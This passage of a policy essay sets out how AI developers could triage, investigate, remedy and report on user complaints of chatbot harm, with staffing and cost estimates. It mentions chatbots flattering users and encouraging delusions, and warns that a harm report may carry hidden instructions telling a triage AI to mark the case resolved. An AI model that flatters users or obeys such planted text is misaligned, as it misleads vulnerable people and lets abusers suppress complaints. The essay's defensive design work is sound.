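| 2. Serious harm that is continuing or could soon happen to others | Doe reports a stalker; a woman in hospital reports a dangerous insulin answer | 24 hours | 3 days |
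| 3. Serious harm that is over and unlikely to recur | A family writes about a hospital stay last year, involving a model that the company has since retired | 3 days | 15 days |
| 4. Less serious harm | A man follows bad advice about a parking ticket and pays £60 more | None needed; an automatic acknowledgement | 30 days |

The case of the woman with diabetes belongs in level 2 even though she is now safe, because the next person to ask may get the same answer. Brooks's case belongs there too. He had recovered when he wrote, but ChatGPT was doing to others what it had done to him, as he had warned it might be.

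The 15-day limit comes from the European rules on medical devices and powerful AI models, and the other time limits are judgement calls. The clock should start when the company or its software receives the report, and stop only when the reporter gets a substantive reply. If staff can't finish in time, they should tell the reporter what they have found and done so far, and when they will write again.

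A reviewer who can't choose between two levels should pick the more urgent one, and only a person should be able to lower a report's level. For level 1 reports, staff also have to consider calling the police or warning a target, starting with the steps that would do the least damage if the report is false.

### How many people it takes

Suppose a developer receives 100,000 reports a week and 1,000 of them describe serious harm. A classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000. Staff then have 5,850 reports to read (900 + 4,950), and nobody reads the remaining 100 serious ones. At 20 minutes each, the reading takes 1,950 hours a week, which requires 65 reviewers reading for 30 hours each. They need the rest of the week for training, meetings and time to recover, because much of what they read is upsetting.

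Sixty-five reviewers is a minimum. Working in shifts, they can read about 35 flagged reports an hour, which is about how many arrive, so they could never clear the backlog from one busy evening. Eighty reviewers would leave some slack. A company that plans only for the average week should expect to fall behind, like the OpenAI team that Pulitzer Center described.

Staff must also read a random sample of the reports that the classifier didn't flag. Of these 94,150 reports, 100 are serious ones that the classifier missed, or about one in 940. A weekly sample of 5,000 would take six more reviewers, at two minutes per report, and would contain about five missed reports. Five is too few to measure how much the classifier misses, but four weeks of samples would contain about 21, enough to estimate that it misses between 60 and 150 serious reports a week.

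Without the sample, managers can't tell whether fewer reports reach staff because the chatbot is safer or because the classifier is missing more of them. Suppose users start to describe a new kind of harm in words that the classifier doesn't recognise, so it catches only half of the serious reports. The number reaching staff would fall from 900 a week to 500, but the weekly sample would contain about 26 serious reports instead of five.

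Automatic systems can miss cases that people would consider obvious. ChatGPT is supposed to alert parents with linked accounts if their teenager seems to be in danger. But no alerts arrived when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, according to the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a unit of the charity Common Sense Media. In total, 450 prompts triggered two parent alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

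OpenAI disputes that the test was realistic, saying that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. Alerts did come for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI may have deliberately set a high threshold to avoid frightening parents needlessly. Either way, it can learn what the alerts miss only by having people read conversations that didn't trigger one.

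### Comparing reports with users in distress

A thousand serious reports a week would be very few compared with the number of ChatGPT users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Gizmodo calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, and that about nine million messages a week showed signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and some users were in both groups. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer estimates.

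Most of these 1.2 million people presumably have no harm to report, because their distress has nothing to do with ChatGPT, and some may find it helpful. But if 1% had been harmed, and they or their relatives wrote in, the company would receive 12,000 serious reports a week instead of 1,000. With the same classifier and the same 99,000 other reports, the company would need at least 175 reviewers to read 15,750 reports. Serious reports would increase twelvefold, but the reading would less than triple because most of the original reading was false alarms, which don't increase.

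Searching all conversations takes far more work than reading the reports people send in. At 30 seconds each, the company would need 2,500 reviewers to read the nine million messages. A company with limited staff should therefore answer people who report harm before it searches conversations.

### Whether AI should read the reports first

At this scale, AI has to read the reports first. If people spent 20 minutes on each of the 100,000 reports, the company would need more than 1,100 reviewers, and the father's message could wait for days behind complaints about slow answers.

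The classifier in the example is also fairly crude. A current language model can read a whole report and its attachments, translate them, check with the reporter whether anyone is in danger now and find related cases. Suppose it catches 98% of serious reports and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Staff would have only 1,970 reports to read, and the minimum number of reviewers would fall from 65 to 22. The model would miss 20 serious reports instead of 100. These rates are invented too, but a developer can measure its own from the random sample. Better AI also helps with long complaints written by chatbots, like those the Financial Ombudsman receives.

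The AI should be able to raise a report's priority but not close any report that mentions serious harm. It also shouldn't be the model that the report is about, because a model trained to treat extravagant praise as normal may not flag a transcript full of it. Reports can also contain hidden instructions, such as a line telling the AI to mark the case as resolved, and a stalker who knows his victim has complained might try this. These precautions are based on judgement, since nobody seems to have compared AI and human triage on real harm reports.

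### Investigating and deciding

Staff should preserve the relevant conversations as soon as a report arrives, before anyone assesses it. The developer then assigns the case to one named investigator, who needs the authority to get answers from engineers. The investigator finds out which version of the model was involved, checks whether other users got similar answers, and files any report that a regulator requires.

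Some cases depend on whether the chatbot's replies were acceptable, and experts often disagree about that. When OpenAI had clinicians rate its models' replies in mental health conversations, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Two clinicians should therefore judge such a case separately, and a third should settle any disagreement. OpenAI could organise this fairly easily, as it already has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who advise on its research.

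The substantive reply should state what the investigator found, what the company will do and by when, what it must keep private, and how to appeal. EU law already entitles people to similar information when a platform removes their posts.

A reviewer should also look at recent cases together every week. Philips says it assessed complaints about its breathing machines one by one, and it took years to recall the machines. If the reviewer finds a fault in the model, the case stays open until engineers have fixed the fault and new reports show that the fix worked.

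### What a developer can offer

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied what followed 1,060 incidents in a public collection of AI harms and controversies. They read 200 closely to develop categories, then had a language model classify all 1,060. The party responsible made a public statement in 51% of the incidents, but people who were harmed received compensation in only 6%. Companies changed the system's design in 11%, removed content or recalled a product in 11%, and discontinued a product or feature in 4%.

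The study's "remedy" category covers 15% of the incidents, but it includes fines and criminal charges, which may do nothing for the person harmed. The study found almost no evidence that anyone had consulted the affected people about what should happen. Statements take little effort to issue, and some were denials or excuses.

These shares are rough. The collection relies mainly on news stories, so it leaves out private settlements and unpublicized repairs and may understate what companies do for people. The language model's labels matched human judgement on 87% of the actions in a test sample, and a few dozen wrong labels could considerably change a share as small as 6%.

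A developer can offer more than money and statements. Most of these remedies are suggestions based on what the people in the earlier cases asked for or lacked.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Stop the harm | Restrict a stalker's account, or block an image generator from editing photographs of a woman who objects |
| Correct the record | Give Doe a signed letter for her employer and family, stating that ChatGPT's scores were not psychological assessments |
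| Explain and apologise | Tell Brooks how the conversation went wrong and that support mishandled his emails |
| Provide the evidence | Give a patient his transcripts, so that his psychiatrist can see what he was told |
| Pay | Refund a subscription, or cover therapy and lost wages |
| Repair the product | Tell the woman with diabetes when the fault is fixed and how the company tested the repair |

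The letter would cost OpenAI almost nothing and might help Doe more than a payment, because the reports had gone to her colleagues as well as her family. An investigator should therefore ask everyone who reports harm what would help them. Some will want only to know that the same thing won't happen to anyone else.

Payments after AI incidents vary widely. A Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 because its autocomplete suggestions had damaged his reputation. A background-check company and its subsidiary provided $10.5 million to people harmed by inaccurate reports, without a court ruling. For small, clear losses, a developer could publish a fixed scale of payments and pay within weeks. Larger claims need lawyers or a mediator. The developer shouldn't make any payment conditional on silence about a danger that still exists.

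### Appeals

A reporter who disagrees should first get a fresh decision from a second person. That person should read the evidence before the first investigator's reasons, because it's easy to agree with a conclusion one has already seen.

If the reporter is still dissatisfied, the case should go to someone outside the product team whose pay doesn't depend on how many people use the chatbot. The best argument for this is OpenAI's release of the flattering version of GPT-4o, when popularity with users outweighed the doubts of its own staff. A product manager who wants to overrule the appeal decision should have to explain why to the board in writing. After the appeal, the reporter should be able to go to an outside body such as an ombudsman, though none yet exists for AI.

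The Digital Services Act gives people at least six months to complain about a platform's decision. A year would be better for reports of serious harm, since some of the people who report it will be in hospital when the decision arrives. If one in ten of the 900 serious cases led to an appeal, and each appeal took three hours, the company would need nine more people.

### Apps built on another company's model

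Many people use a model without knowing who made it, because it runs inside another company's app. In 2024, when Snapchat users reported an answer from My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, the report went only to Snapchat, according to the Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards*. OpenAI and Microsoft had reporting forms that these users could fill in, but they had to find them on the developers' websites. Neither company required app makers to forward the reports they received. Google Play required Android apps with generative AI to include a reporting function, though the website versions of those apps didn't necessarily have one. Developers may have changed their rules since then.

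The Center for American Progress wants users to be able to report to the app maker and the AI developer at once. It points out that an app maker has no reason to pass on a complaint that reveals it is breaking the developer's rules. The developer can also see patterns across apps. If ten apps each get one complaint about the same dangerous answer, only the company that supplied the model to all ten can tell that the complaints come from one fault.

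A developer's contracts could require each app to name the company behind its model, offer a reporting form that goes to both companies, and forward reports of serious harm within a day, along with a code that identifies the conversation. The deadline is short because developers often delete conversations from other companies' apps quickly. OpenAI's standard limit has been 30 days, and some customers arrange for it to store nothing. In that case, the app maker would have the only copy of the conversation, so the contract should require the app maker to preserve it. Whichever company the person wrote to should send the reply, so that neither can leave it to the other.

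This process only partly works for models that anyone can download and run. Their developers have no contract with most of the people who use them and never see the conversations. They can still accept reports, test for the fault and publish a corrected version, but they can't make anybody install it.

### Figures to publish

The most important figure is the share of reports that got a substantive reply, broken down by severity. An auditor should check a random sample of the replies so that vague ones aren't counted as substantive.

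The company should also publish the median time to a substantive reply, counting unanswered reports as still waiting. Otherwise, a company that answers 5% of reports within an hour and ignores the rest could publish a median of an hour or less. With the ignored reports included, it would have no median to publish, because more than half of the reporters never heard back.

The next figure is the share of appeals that changed the decision. A high share suggests careless first decisions, but a share near zero may mean that the second person upholds every decision without much scrutiny. Outside bodies overturned about half of the platform decisions they reviewed in the EU in early 2025, so an internal appeal process that almost never changes a decision would look suspicious. The number of appeals should appear beside this share, because a low number may mean that people don't know they can appeal.

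The last figure is the number of repairs that began with a harm report, along with the number of later reports of the same fault. It is the hardest to inflate because each repair should have a regression test that the old model fails and the new one passes. If a company receives 50,000 serious reports in a year and can't trace any repair to them, it is either not learning from them or not tracking which repairs they led to.

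All of these figures should include reports made through other companies' apps. Outsiders can check the first two by filing a few hundred unrelated test reports and counting the answers.

### Cost

Investigating a report takes longer than reading it. At 250 words a minute, reading Brooks's million words would take 67 hours. Software can find the important passages, so the average serious case might take four hours. At that rate, the 900 serious reports in the first example would need 120 investigators. Adding 80 reviewers, six people to read the random sample and nine to handle appeals would bring the staff to 215. At $150,000 each, they would cost about $32 million a year, before any compensation for people who were harmed.

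OpenAI's revenue was already running at more than $10 billion a year by mid-2025, so this would have been about 0.3% of it. OpenAI could afford it even if the estimate is five times too low. Cox reported that people already read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve the models, so OpenAI evidently pays for human readers to improve its products.

Round-the-clock staffing is harder for small companies. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about six employees (168 hours a week divided by 30 hours each), which is half the staff of a companion app maker with a dozen people. Several small companies could share a night service, or their model supplier could run one and charge them for it. An app maker that can't arrange either shouldn't offer a companion to teenagers.

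### The legal risk of knowing

A company's lawyers may worry that a good process will produce evidence against the company. If an investigator writes that the model encouraged a delusion, a family's lawyer can ask for the document and use it to show that the company knew. The risk is real, but its size is hard to estimate because nobody seems to have compared companies that investigate thoroughly with companies that don't.

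Ignoring reports protects a developer poorly. Doe's emails became evidence when OpenAI received them, and the lack of any further reply is now part of her case. A record showing that someone read her notice the same day and restricted the account would have helped OpenAI in court. Logs can also support a company's version of events. Xiao and colleagues describe how Tesla, facing a lawsuit over a crash, released the car's records to suggest that the driver was at fault.

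The law reduces some of the risk. American federal courts generally don't allow a later repair as proof that a product was defective, or an offer to settle as proof that a claim was valid. In England and Wales, an apology isn't by itself an admission of negligence. Legislators could also give AI developers the protection that American device makers have when they report harm to the regulator.

Lawyers should advise on individual cases, but they shouldn't run the process. If they decide which reports staff may investigate, they will tend to avoid the ones most likely to reveal a serious fault, and the company needs to investigate those first.
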